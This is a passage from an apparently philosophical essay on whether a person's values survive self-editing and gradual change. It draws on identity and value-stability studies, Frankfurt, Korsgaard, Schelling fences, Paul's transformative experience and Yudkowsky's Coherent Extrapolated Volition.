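People are more wary when the improvement is to their own character. According to Strohminger and Nichols, a 2008 study by Riis, Simmons and Goodwin found that people are reluctant to take drugs that enhance traits they consider fundamental to the self, with empathy and kindness at the top of the list. According to Levine's summary of Strohminger's case in *The self is moral*, people say they would refuse an imaginary pill to improve their moral character because taking it would mean abandoning their selves.

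This is hard to reconcile with Tobia's results, since a kinder person should still seem like the same person. Perhaps people think they are kind enough already, or dislike getting kindness from a pill. They may also be less reluctant when an actual drug promises a benefit. But if the answers are sincere, many people would protect the traits that Ruth edited, even from changes that sound like improvements. Ruth felt no such reluctance because she thought she was only easing her grief.

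A person's attitude to their own change may affect how others see it. In The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium* on Tobia's work, Jennifer Rowe asked whether people would be more willing to call Gage the same man if he consciously embraced his new character. *Addiction, Identity, Morality* reports an experiment in which participants rated, from 0 to 100, how much a man's identity had changed. The average was 75.8 if he endorsed his moral change and 79.7 if he didn't. Whether he became good or bad made no difference if he endorsed the change, but if he didn't, becoming bad seemed to change him more.

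So approval affects people's judgements, but only very slightly, by four points in a hundred. Participants thought he had changed a great deal either way.

### The same person, or only similar

*Nothing Personal* (Starmans and Bloom, 2018) argues that many of these experiments confuse similarity with identity. Someone who says "he's not the same man" may only mean that he has changed a lot. Identical twins can be alike in every way and still be two people. Jim without his conscience is very unlike the old Jim, but nobody thinks his debts have been cancelled. De Freitas and co-authors (2018) replied that the simplest reading of the evidence is that people do regard moral goodness as the quality that defines a person.

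Lithuanian has one phrase for being the very same thing, *tas pats*, and another for being the same in kind, *toks pats*. When the researchers Berniūnas and Dranseika explained the difference to Lithuanian participants, more of them agreed that someone who had lost his memories was still the same person. The wording of older experiments may therefore explain some of the apparent importance of memory, and perhaps of morality too.

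In *The moral self and moral duties*, Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020) reasoned that people who really think a loved one is gone should also feel that they owe less to whoever is left. To test this, they asked 290 participants to imagine a mad scientist swapping the brains of somebody close to them and a stranger. Later in the scenario, there is only enough medicine to save one of the two patients.

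If the operation left both minds unchanged, 18 per cent of participants said neither patient was their loved one. This rose to 32 per cent if both patients lost their memories and 40 per cent if both lost their moral conscience. Seven per cent of participants would save neither patient if both minds were unchanged, compared with 5 per cent after memory loss and 23 per cent after the loss of conscience.

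Everett and colleagues then ran a preregistered second study, in which 288 people chose whether to take one of the patients home and care for them. The main effect did not appear this time. The share who said that neither patient was their loved one was 26 per cent with no mental change, 31 per cent after memory loss and 33 per cent after the loss of conscience, but these differences were not statistically significant. The researchers could not explain why the effect disappeared, since the two studies asked almost the same questions.

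The results of the medicine experiment also have another possible explanation. A woman might refuse to save a patient who has no conscience because he is dangerous, even though she is sure he is her brother. So the experiments give only limited support to the claim that people are thinking about identity in the strict sense.

Even clear results would not settle what these judgements can prove. In *Do You Remember Who You Are?*, Gligorov and Langston (2021) use the dementia research to argue that shared moral beliefs matter most to people's sense of who they are, but they add that the data don't show what a self-concept should ideally contain. Register gives such evidence a larger role in *Does cognitive psychology imply pluralism about the self?*, because he thinks how we conceive of the self partly determines what a self is.

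Register may be right about selves, but that wouldn't tell us when a value survives. The experimenters stipulate that Jim has lost his conscience, so nobody has to work out whether he has. That is the difficult part in Ruth's case, because people who agree that losing one's values means losing oneself can still disagree about whether she has lost anything when her view of honesty changes. The studies show that people care a great deal about moral character, which is a good reason to want a criterion that tracks it, but they don't show which criterion tracks it correctly.

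### How much values change in an ordinary life

In surveys across many countries, younger people give more importance to novelty and independence, and older people to security, tradition and conformity. A single survey can't show whether people become more cautious as they age or whether those born earlier were always more cautious. To tell these apart, researchers have to follow the same people for years.

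Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, from 2008 to 2020. In seven surveys, participants rated the importance of nine broad values, including security, pleasure, power and benevolence. The researchers correlated each person's ranking of the values in 2008 with their ranking in 2020. A correlation of 1 means the order was identical, and 0 means the two rankings were unrelated.

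The average was 0.61, so most people's priorities changed but stayed recognisable. Baby-boomers were the most stable at 0.64, and Millennials the least at 0.48. A few people almost reversed their original order of priorities. Over the twelve years, Millennials came to care more about security and less about excitement and power, while the oldest generation showed no clear change. The generations also differed at the outset, with Millennials valuing pleasure more than the other generations did. So ageing and when people were born both seem to matter, though most of the change within individuals happens when they are young.

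Leijen and colleagues also measured whether the people who cared most about a value were still the ones who cared most about it later. The average correlation was 0.53 between the first two rounds, a year apart, and 0.44 over the whole twelve years. If all the instability in the first year were noise in people's answers, a rough calculation would put the underlying stability over the remaining eleven years at about 0.83 (0.44 divided by 0.53). People's values probably change more slowly than the raw correlations suggest. Short studies of other groups also find low correlations. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* cites a study of Australian adults in which the correlation after two years ranged from 0.26 for power to 0.58 for self-direction.

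Hardly anyone in these panels would meet a standard of exact sameness, even after a year of ordinary life. But the panels give little support to the idea that adults' values disappear within a decade or so. They can't test Hanson's much larger claims about cultural change over thousands of years. Participants also all answer questions about the same list of values, so someone who came to care about something entirely new would have no way to report it.

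### Predicting one's own future values

Someone who approves an edit to herself has to guess what she will care about afterwards. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, found that people may be bad at this even without any edits. In their study of values, 2,717 adults rated the importance of ten of them. Some then answered as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to ten years later. The researchers compared, for instance, how much 30-year-olds expected to change by 40 with how much 40-year-olds thought they had changed since 30. At every age, people predicted less change than those ten years older remembered. The gap shrank with age but remained among people over 50.

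Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study relied on people's memories of their past selves when it should have used data on actual change. People might predict their future well but exaggerate how different they used to be.

Quoidbach and colleagues partly checked their results against an American panel study that tested the personalities of 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. The two tests correlated at 0.52. In their own sample, present personality correlated at 0.51 with remembered past personality and at 0.65 with predicted future personality. This suggests that people remembered their past personalities accurately and underestimated how much they would change. But the panel's correlation was lowered by the noise that comes from answering a questionnaire on two different days, and describing present and future selves in one sitting adds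 much less noise. The prediction error may therefore be smaller than it looks. The check also covered only personality, not values.

Another of their studies avoided most of the problems with memory by asking 7,130 people about simple facts, such as the name of their best friend and their favourite kind of music. People still expected fewer changes over the next decade than older participants reported over the last one.

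Results from a three-wave study of American adults, which didn't depend on memory, point the other way. Harris and Busseri (2019) compared how satisfied people expected to be with their lives in ten years with how satisfied they were nine years later. According to their reply to critics, *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* (2020), most people were either accurate or expected too much change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) answered that this analysis relied on average trends and missed differences between individuals. Harris and Busseri dispute this criticism.

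Life satisfaction is not a value, so both sides could be right. Neither team asked people to predict their values and then checked ten years later. Until somebody does, the illusion is plausible for values but not firmly established. It would matter most in the small-steps case. The father knows exactly what each edit will do, but if he assumes he will remain more or less the man he is today, he has little reason to ask where two hundred edits will lead.

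### Real change and noise

People don't always give the same answer to the same moral question, even over a few days. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked participants to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including years of life to be gained, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and drinking before the diagnosis. Each session contained sixty pairs. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered so that participants would not recognise them.

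The main results come from 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. On average, they departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair of patients 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They were least consistent when several features favoured each patient.

The researchers also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session to estimate how much weight the person gave each feature. Models from different sessions matched slightly less closely as more time passed. The researchers divided participants at the median on both measures, forming four groups.

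| Answers to repeated pairs | Weights on the features | People | What happened over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| More stable | More stable | 147 | Relied increasingly on the most important feature |
| More stable | Less stable | 49 | Also simplified, from a more complicated start |
| Less stable | More stable | 55 | Kept using many features, with little change |
| Less stable | Less stable | 153 | Kept using many features and shifted their weights |

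Keswani and colleagues consider a change legitimate if it comes from reflection or from adopting new values, but not if it comes from tiredness, distraction or another morally arbitrary cause. An AI that learns from people's choices should follow the legitimate changes and ignore the rest. Depending on the method, such systems had an error rate between 5 and 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least stable participants than for the 147 people in the first group.

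Two weeks is too short to reveal much real change in values, and the participants were ordinary people judging imaginary patients, not doctors allocating real kidneys. The study is more useful for estimating how inconsistent someone's answers will be when their values haven't changed. If the faithful upload disagreed with the original woman's earlier answers on one difficult case in ten, that wouldn't show that the copying had failed, because she might have disagreed with herself just as often.

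Researchers can't tell from the choices alone which kind of change has taken place. Suppose two participants both stop counting a patient's drinking against him. One is tired and has begun to skip that line. The other has thought about her uncle, who drank after his wife died, and has decided it is unfair to hold a habit like his against a sick man. Their answers from then on could be identical, and researchers could only find the difference by asking them for their reasons.

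## Whether approval on reflection is enough

Someone who changed her mind after thinking about her uncle will probably stand by the change, while someone who skipped a line would take it back as soon as she noticed. The reflective endorsement criterion relies on this difference and sets no limit on how far the new values may be from the old ones. Ruth's new view of honesty easily meets the criterion, though it failed the standard of exact sameness.

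But Ruth also approved of weakening her grief, and the contented convert approves of what the officials did to her. So it matters when a person approves, and how her judgement has already been changed by then.

### Endorsing a motive

In Harry Frankfurt's work on desires about desires, which offers one account of endorsement, a person endorses a desire when she wants it to be the one that moves her to act. He calls this a second-order volition. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of someone who wants to want to concentrate on her work. Wanting to have a desire isn't enough for endorsement. Frankfurt describes a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them better, but doesn't want to take the drug. An unwilling addict craves the drug but also wants to abstain, and wants to act on the desire to abstain. Another addict has the same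 two desires but doesn't care which one he acts on. Frankfurt calls him a wanton, a term that also covers children and nonhuman animals, according to a second set of notes from MIT OpenCourseWare.

The contented convert meets this standard, because she is loyal to the government and wants loyalty to guide her. But in a passage quoted in Pomona College course notes, Frankfurt writes that someone can still feel the lack of free will on realising that the match between his will and his wishes is "not his own doing but only a happy chance". Officials brought about the match in the convert's case, but she doesn't mind, so she doesn't feel this lack.

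In his later articles, after Watson had objected to this account, Frankfurt put more weight on wholeheartedness, which means being undivided about the motives one identifies with. The philosopher Scanlon, rereading twenty-five years of these articles, saw Frankfurt shift from asking which desires are a person's own to describing an ideal of psychic health. The convert meets the standard of wholeheartedness even better, because she has no doubts about her work, though she probably had some before her conversion.

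In *The Sources of Normativity*, lectures she first gave in 1992, Christine Korsgaard (2024) connects endorsement with reasons. People can step back from a desire and ask whether it is really a reason to act. If the desire withstands this scrutiny, they have a reason, so Korsgaard says the word "reason" refers to "reflective success".

Christine Korsgaard's best example shows how reflection can remove a value. A lawyer's rich client has died and left his money to medical research. The lawyer then finds a later will that leaves everything to a worthless nephew, who will spend it on beer and comic books. She could destroy it and nobody would know. She would disapprove of herself for doing so, but she has read David Hume and accepts his explanation that people disapprove of injustice because unjust acts tend to undermine the system of justice. Destroying this will would not undermine that system,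 so her disapproval now seems to have no basis, and she is inclined to do whatever is most useful.

Korsgaard then asks why the lawyer should stop there, since the lawyer can also question whether usefulness is a reason. Korsgaard's answer follows Immanuel Kant, who held that a person should act only on a principle that she could will as a law. Not everyone will accept stopping there. Two lawyers could start with the same values, reflect with equal care and reach opposite conclusions, one keeping the will and the other burning it. Each would endorse her own conclusion, so by this criterion the original values would survive in both, even though the two disagree about something important.

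### Three kinds of approval

A person can give her approval at different times:

- **Approval beforehand:** the self who is about to change approves of the next change.
- **Approval afterwards:** the changed self approves of the change that produced it.
- **Approval from the start:** the self who existed before any of the changes approves of the final result.

If there is only one change and the person knows what it will do, approval beforehand and approval from the start are the same. They can differ when there are several changes. In the small-steps case, the father approved of every edit both before and after it was made, but at the start he would not have approved of the final result.

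Scott Alexander describes a similar case, with numbers, in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*. Somebody offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses, because he doesn't want people to die. Then he is offered the same sum for a pill that would lower his reluctance to murder by 1 per cent. He accepts, because with 99 per cent of his pacifism he would still be very unlikely to kill anybody, and he could save lives by giving the million to charity. He is then offered the same deal again.

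Suppose that each pill makes Gandhi one point less pacifist and earns him a million dollars, and that each Gandhi is comfortable with becoming up to five points less pacifist, but no further. The original Gandhi would happily stop at 95 per cent with five million dollars. But the Gandhi at 95 per cent decides whether to take the sixth pill, and he thinks 90 would be fine. He also finds the original a little self-righteous. At 90 per cent he is willing to go down to 85, and if this continues he reaches zero after a hundred pills, with a hundred million dollars.

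Gandhi approves of each pill just before he takes it, because it moves him only one point, and he can approve of it afterwards too. But the original Gandhi would not approve of the sixth pill or any of the ninety-four that follow. Like Parfit's strong connectedness, approval can link every Gandhi to the next without linking the first to the last.

A reader of *On the limits of idealized values* suggested that people could safely improve themselves by small steps if, after each step, they approved the next. That may work when the early steps give someone more time to think or remove a danger that was distorting her judgement. Gandhi's pills are different because each one weakens the concern that would lead him to object to the next.

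### Fixing a limit in advance

If Gandhi can see where this will lead, he might treat the first pill as a decision to take all hundred, and refuse it. But then he gives up a million dollars to avoid a change that almost nobody would notice. Alexander suggests a fixed limit instead, such as swearing to take only five pills. If Gandhi doesn't trust his oath, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence, after the Schelling point, an arbitrary place that becomes special because everyone treats it as the dividing line.

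He has the same trouble with a computer game. He means to stop at midnight, but at midnight ten more minutes seem worth having, and at ten past so do another ten. If he has decided beforehand to stop at midnight, his choice then is between stopping and probably playing all night.

The friend's threat works only while Gandhi cares more about his possessions than about the next million. He may continue to if the pills affect only his pacifism. But the father's edits make him content whatever happens, so before long he wouldn't mind losing the house. He would do better to have someone else control the editing equipment.

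Gandhi also has to choose the right place for the fence before he has learned anything from the changes. This matters little in his case because he already opposes murder. But a young man who grew up despising the family next door, and who fears he might soften, could make a friend promise to keep him away from them. That fence would protect his contempt just as effectively as Gandhi's protects pacifism.

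Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, express a limit of this kind mathematically. They write about AI systems that influence what people want, but their rules would also apply to Gandhi. Δ(t) is the distance at time t between a person's expected preferences and the preferences she would have had under some baseline, such as minimal interference. One rule caps Δ(t) at every moment, and another caps its sum over time.

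Suppose Gandhi takes one pill a week, and each pill adds 1 to his distance from a baseline in which he takes none. A maximum distance of 5 stops him after the fifth pill, as the oath would. A budget of 100 for the total distance, summed week by week, works less well. The first five weeks use up 15. If he then takes no more pills, he still uses 5 a week, so the budget runs out seventeen weeks later. A limit on the total therefore penalises lasting changes, including those that everybody wanted. Kanwal and Tran also acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate if the person is already on a course of addiction or violence.

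Another approach requires every self along the way to agree. Carroll and colleagues, in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), took inspiration from a test in game theory, where a deal is sound if none of the parties would ever prefer to leave it. If Gandhi's selves are the parties, five pills are acceptable because each self prefers that outcome to no pills. A sixth is not, because the original Gandhi would withdraw. But as Kanwal and Tran point out, doing nothing always satisfies this rule, so in practice following it would often mean doing nothing. The rule also gives the first self a veto, however bad he is, so the cruel Phineas could block the accident that would make him kind.

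Approval from the start looks much better if the first self can reflect before giving his verdict. The young man might change his mind if he spent an evening hearing how the neighbours had once helped his mother. People can also give up a value without deciding that it was false. Korsgaard, explaining the views of the philosopher Bernard Williams, describes people who gave up the ideals of masculinity and femininity, and stopped using the words, because they decided that nobody could flourish while trying to live up to them. Someone who prized her femininity at twenty might reach the same conclusion if she could see how it had confined her.

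The original Gandhi could reflect for years on the murderer he would become and still be horrified. Usually nobody can ask the original self, who no longer exists by the time the changes are complete. Uploads could get around this by saving copies of themselves. Before his first edit, the father could save a copy and arrange for a friend to start it after every twentieth edit, show it his current life and explain the reasons for each change. The copy would be a person with claims of its own, and starting it only to ask a question would be a grave act. But it would probably object to the edits long before the children went hungry.

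### Approval that the change itself installs

Approval afterwards is much easier to obtain. Carlsmith argues in *On the limits of idealized values* that "Self-ratification is too cheap". If a process gives a person new values, she has every reason to be glad of it, because it led her to pursue what she now values. This is true of a great many processes and values. Anyone who could brainwash a person into caring only about paperclips could probably also make her describe the brainwashing as enlightenment.

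In the convert's case, the officials wouldn't need to install the approval separately. Once the journalist values loyalty to the government, she can conclude for herself that the drug was a kindness. She'll reach the same conclusion however long she reflects, even if she reasons without error, because she is judging the drug by the values it gave her.

Korsgaard discusses moral philosophers who faced an early form of this problem. Hume thought the moral sense supports itself, because people approve of it when they use it to judge its own workings. Before him, Francis Hutcheson had imagined an opponent who said that people approve of a moral sense that favours benevolence and would deplore one that favoured malice. That judgement is trivial if it comes from the benevolent sense itself. Hutcheson answered that people can also judge their moral sense from other points of view, including self-interest.

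That is a fair answer for ordinary people, since their self-interest developed partly independently of their morals and might well have conflicted with them. It is much less reassuring about an edited mind. An editor who installed malice could adjust the person's self-interest to match, and she would then approve of the change from every point of view she has.

Adding more levels of reflection doesn't help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains that manipulation or oppression can taint a person's judgements about her desires as easily as the desires themselves. If those judgements need checking by higher ones, the higher ones need checking too, without end. Many philosophers have responded by adding conditions on how the reflection came about.

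Kanwal and Tran's rule of reflective endorsement relies on approval afterwards. They judge the whole course of a person's changes by her preferences at the end, and require that her dissatisfaction be small. The journalist would meet this requirement perfectly. Kanwal and Tran could still reject her case, but only through their other rules, which limit influence and forbid worsening factual errors.

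A successor's regret can be good evidence against a change, even though its satisfaction is poor evidence for one. If a man has had every opportunity to come to like his new values and still wishes he had never acquired them, something has probably gone wrong. Regret isn't conclusive, since a manipulator could install that too. For example, the officials might have made the journalist ashamed of every article she had written.

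### What makes a change legitimate

If the convert's approval counts for so little, it is natural to look at how she came to give it. The researcher Nora Ammann takes this approach in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*. She argues that some changes in values are legitimate and some are not, and that AI systems should neither cause the illegitimate ones nor prevent the legitimate ones. In her usage, legitimacy depends on the process of change and not on whether the new values are good, since people would usually judge that differently by the old values than by the new ones.

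People have views about how their preferences change as well as about the result. Franklin and colleagues call these preference-change preferences in *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022). A timid woman may want to become braver and still object to somebody using subliminal messages to make her so. A general rule that separates good methods from bad ones is harder to state.

One possible test is whether the same method could have instilled any other values. *On the limits of idealized values* considers an orator who could convince his audience of anything, which is a good reason to distrust what he does convince them of. The officials' drug would presumably fail the test too, since they could have used it to make the journalist loyal to anyone. But Carlsmith sees that the test also counts against some ordinary attachments, such as people's love for the town they grew up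 in, since most would have loved a different town if they had grown up there.

The test also misses influences that work only because of their content. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists. It contains no falsehoods or logical errors, and no other book would have the same effect. An altruist who learns that it would convert her too is inclined to call it brainwashing, but if she read it, she would call it a truer and more compelling vision of life. Her judgments before and after reading it conflict, and the content test can't settle the matter because the novel passes.

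His other example is a machine that produces bliss. People who spend time in it come to see that time as the highest good, because their brains receive such strong reward signals. These signals are stronger than those from travel, good food or romantic love, but not different in kind. A visitor who now cares about many things besides pleasure would come out caring mostly about the machine. Carlsmith doesn't think the facts about the machine determine whether she has become addicted or has discovered how good the experience is.

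Another test is based on the person's history. In John Christman's version, which *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 2020) quotes, a desire can be her own if she did not resist its development when she paid attention to that process, or would not have resisted had she paid attention. Her self-reflection at the time must also have been uninhibited, and she must be minimally rational and not deceiving herself.

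This handles the drug case well, because the journalist would have fought the drug if she had known it was in her water. Suppose a second woman has the same character and opinions as the convert but came to them over thirty years in the civil service. Examining the two minds as they are now would reveal no difference, yet most people think only one of the women has grounds for complaint, and a test based on history can explain why.

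It works less well for the version in which the officials persuade her. She considers every argument and finds each one convincing, so in one sense she doesn't resist, but she would if she learned who had designed them. The answer therefore depends on how much of the process she has to know about. People can also dislike the way they acquired something they value. A pianist may love playing and still hate what her teacher did to make her practise.

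Ammann suggests that a change is legitimate to the extent that the person directs it and can slow, stop or redirect it. She compares people who come to love jazz. Daniel fell asleep at a concert but suspects that he is missing something, so he listens attentively for weeks until he begins to hear what a friend hears in the music. He could have given up at any point. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love it. Finley watches the jazz videos that a recommendation system keeps offering and ends up obsessed. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate, Elsa's illegitimate and Finley's somewhere in between.

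The freedom to stop isn't always desirable, however. Some good changes are dangerous to stop halfway. People also give up this freedom deliberately, for example by entering a strict religious order that will shape what they want. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers hold that a person under such constraints isn't autonomous even if she chose them freely. Others worry that this view only expresses disapproval of her way of life. Gandhi's fence raises the same difficulty, since it protects him by taking away his later freedom to continue.

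The table applies each test to five of these changes. A "yes" in the second or third column counts against the change, as does a "no" in the last.

| Change | Could the method have installed quite different values? | Would the person have resisted it at the time? | Could the person have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug in the journalist's water | Yes | Yes, if she had known | No |
| The egoist novel | No | Probably not while reading | Yes |
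| The bliss machine | Probably | Probably not once inside | Perhaps only at first |
| Daniel's jazz | To some extent | No | Yes |
| The father's two hundred edits | Yes | No | Yes |

The drug fails all three tests. The father fails the content test, because his equipment could have given him any motive he asked for. But that is true of all direct editing, so a violent man who used the same equipment to remove his pleasure in hurting people would fail too. The father passes the tests based on history and on freedom to stop, because he attended to each edit and could have cancelled any of them. But as the edits went on, he lost the motive to stop.

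A fair process prevents other people from taking someone's values away, but she may still lose them by herself. Requiring the first self's approval covers the father's case, and testing the process still helps us decide whose reflection to trust. The two requirements work best together, at least where the first self can judge the result.

### When nobody can judge beforehand

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if a person can't know what it is like until she has had it, and if it also changes what she cares about. Becoming a parent is one example, and immersion in a completely unfamiliar culture may be another. Paul also imagines being offered the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have already become vampires are delighted and say that no human could understand.

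Under ordinary theories of rational choice, a person should decide how good each outcome would be and weigh it by its probability. If Paul is right, someone considering parenthood can't decide how good it would be, because she doesn't know how the life would feel or which values she will judge it by once she is a parent. Asking parents is useful, but their approval comes after the change, as the vampires' does.

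Paul suggests that the person can choose according to whether she wants to discover what the new life would be like. This is a sensible way to decide, but it isn't approval of the result, because she can be curious about what she would become without having any idea whether she would approve of it. The suggestion is also most attractive when the worst outcome is tolerable. It would be reckless, for example, for a parent to remove her love for her children to find out what that is like.

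Agnes Callard thinks that people can do better than choose blindly. They can aspire, which for her means working towards a value they don't yet fully grasp. Daniel, for example, dimly senses that jazz is worth loving, and this gives him a reason to keep listening that is neither his old indifference nor the love he will have later. Callard calls such reasons proleptic because they anticipate a value the person can't fully appreciate yet. As he listens, Daniel can notice his own progress, compare what he hears with what his friend told him, and decide that he was wrong about jazz.

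On this account, approval develops throughout the change as the person learns, with the old self guiding the process. This explains why Ruth's change of view about honesty looks so different from her later edits. She already cared about being truthful and was trying to understand what that required. When she later weakened her attachments, she was getting rid of a feeling that had become odd to her rather than trying to love in a better way.

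Aspiration covers only some changes, since people don't usually have an inkling of every value they later acquire. An inkling also doesn't guarantee that things will go well. Elsa may have joined the cult because she sensed that her life lacked something, and a clever cult would encourage her to think of herself as an aspirant. She would still need to be able to find out that she was mistaken.

Richard Pettigrew asks instead whose values should count when a choice will change them. He argues that a person should give some weight to the values of her past and future selves as well as her present one, and choose the option with the highest weighted average. He leaves her considerable freedom in setting the weights.

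Suppose Ruth is considering her last edits. Her past and present selves rate a life on the ward, with its grief, at 6 out of 10 and a life of studying knots at 2. Her future self will rate the knots at 9 if she makes the edits, and the ward at 6 if she doesn't. With equal weights for past, present and future, the edits score (2 + 2 + 9) ÷ 3, or about 4.3, and staying as she is scores 6, so she should not make the edits. If the future self counts for 60 per cent, the edits score 6.2, slightly more than staying as she is.

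These invented figures show both the appeal of the method and its danger. Neither the present self nor the enthusiastic convert decides the matter alone. But if a modified Ruth lived for a thousand years and every year of her life had the same weight, the fifty-five years before the edits would hardly count, and the edits would score about 8.6. An editor could also make the future self so enthusiastic that she rated her life of knots at 20 on the old scale, and then the edits would win even with equal weights for past, present and future.

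Someone using Pettigrew's method could give less weight to future selves whose values came from drugs or deliberate tampering, but she would need a view about which changes are legitimate. She could also give extra weight to the selves she started with, which would move the method closer to approval from the start. The average helps her balance the selves' claims once she has decided how much weight to give each, but it doesn't tell her whether the outweighed values have survived.

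The incomprehensible advanced self is the hardest case for all the views discussed here. It approves of what it has become, but so would nearly any being in its position. The people who began the enhancements may well have been aspirants, but they couldn't check where the later enhancements led. No present human can approve of the result in advance, because none understands it. Someone could enhance a volunteer until she understood it and then ask for her verdict, but by then she might have become a second advanced self.

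## Whether idealised selves can speak for us

The people who began the enhancements can't judge the advanced self because they can't understand it, and its own approval proves little. But we can still ask what they would have thought if they had understood it. The idealised extrapolation criterion relies on questions like this, about what we would want if we knew more, thought better and had the character we wish for. This judge is hypothetical, so nobody has to wake a saved copy, but somebody has to work out what the judge would conclude, and there may be more than one answer.

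### Advice from a better-informed self

Philosophers developed ideal-adviser theories partly to explain how people can be wrong about their own good. Peter Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and longs for milk because it is familiar. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has full and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body and situation and makes no mistakes in reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for Lonnie even while he craves milk.

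An idealised self may advise us to do something it would not do itself. Michael Smith illustrates this with Watson's example of a squash player who has just lost. A fully rational player would walk over and shake the winner's hand. The actual player is so angry that he would hit the winner if he got that close, so his fully rational self would advise him to leave the court. For Smith, this advice determines what the player has reason to do.

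David Lewis held that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He took valuing something to mean wanting to want it, and conditions to be ideal when we imagine the thing as fully as possible. A disposition can exist before anything triggers it, as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. So people can have values they have never thought about.

All these theories support Ruth's new view of honesty. If she had vividly imagined how her remarks sounded to a frightened patient, she would probably have agreed years earlier that some of them were only blunt.

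### Values we might hold without knowing it

In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom uses Lewis's theory to argue that people could seek posthuman goods without abandoning their present values. Chimpanzees can't understand human ambitions, philosophy or the subtleties of human friendship, and we may be just as unable to imagine the concerns of a radically enhanced person. But we might want to have some of those concerns if we were fully acquainted with them and thinking clearly. If so, they are already values for us by Lewis's definition, because we have that disposition now.

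Some of our values clearly exceed our abilities. Ruth, a nurse, wants nobody to die alone, but she can't sit with everybody. But Bostrom's argument also covers goods that no present human can describe. Vaccari objects in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* (2019) that unknowns cannot be reasons. He could agree to try kite-surfing without knowing what it feels like, because he can tell himself that it is safe and fun and that he likes flying. Nobody can give such reasons for a good beyond human understanding.

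This is a strong objection to choosing a posthuman life on the basis of Bostrom's argument. It is weaker against the claim that such a life might contain things we value, since clear fluids were good for Lonnie before he knew any reason to drink them. Bostrom lacks a way to find out which posthuman goods we are disposed to value. Suppose scientists enhanced a chimpanzee until it enjoyed philosophy. They might have revealed something that had always been a value for the chimpanzee, or they might have made a new kind of animal with new values. The enhanced animal would be equally enthusiastic in both cases. Similarly, the advanced self's activity may be one of our values, but Lewis's theory alone gives us no reason to think it is.

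### What Yudkowsky proposed

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) applied idealisation to all of humanity. It starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. He guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but it is in box B. Someone who knew this and handed him box A would be doing what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B, and Frankfurt uses the term differently.

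The Fred who knows the diamond is in box B differs so little from the real one that people just say "Fred wants box B." Other questions need a much longer extrapolation. Yudkowsky makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and asks what code he would write for an AI. Fred would need years of education, and he might write different code depending on how those years went. But some of his present wishes already apply. He may not know what a paperclip is, but he wouldn't want anyone to turn the solar system into paperclips.

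Humanity's CEV is what people would wish for if, among other improvements, they "knew more" and "thought faster". Fred would know more if he could see into the boxes. Yudkowsky stretches thinking faster to include thinking better. For example, someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, prefer a simple method using three ropes and a teddy bear.

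The third is that they were more like the people they wish they were. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to murder Steve, and he explains that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. In fact, Fred hates Steve and has invented this explanation. He also thinks hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become a being of pure energy who hates nobody. This hope would grow stronger over the years, even after he learned that such beings are a myth. With less hatred, he would be horrified that he had ever wanted to kill Steve. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

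The fourth improvement is that people "had grown up farther together". Nobody develops in isolation, so the extrapolation has to include people's influence on one another, particularly the influences that make them kinder. It may leave out influences they would rather not have, such as the most compelling trash television.

Yudkowsky's other clauses deal with what to do with the results:

- **Convergence:** where the outcome depends on decisions that humanity has not made yet, CEV should leave the options open.
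- **Coherence:** CEV should act on wishes that support one another. This is not a majority vote, because a strong and clear preference held by 10 per cent of people can outweigh a mild and confused one held by 60 per cent.
- **Extrapolated as we wish:** before using one of Fred's desires, the procedure asks whether he would want it to count.
- **Interpreted as we wish:** the procedure can rewrite itself or replace itself with something else.

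The last clause matters because Yudkowsky intended CEV as a starting point. Its main purpose is to find out what arrangement people would want next, and they might not choose CEV.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky gives three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. **Spread** is unpredictability. If there is a 30 per cent chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow, her extrapolated volition about bananas has some spread. **Muddle** is self-contradiction, as when she wouldn't want a banana if she got one but would complain if she didn't. **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now. At a short distance she would readily agree once she heard the explanation, at a medium distance she would need a long education before the result seemed obvious, and at a long distance she would find it incomprehensible.

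Yudkowsky thinks that in everyday life nobody should act on more than short-distance extrapolations of another adult's wishes, because people are bad at extrapolating and too eager to interfere in others' lives for those people's own good. If someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, no politician should claim to be carrying out that person's real will. Yudkowsky relaxes this rule for an extremely powerful AI, because letting someone make a disastrous wish after a warning would hardly be better than killing them.

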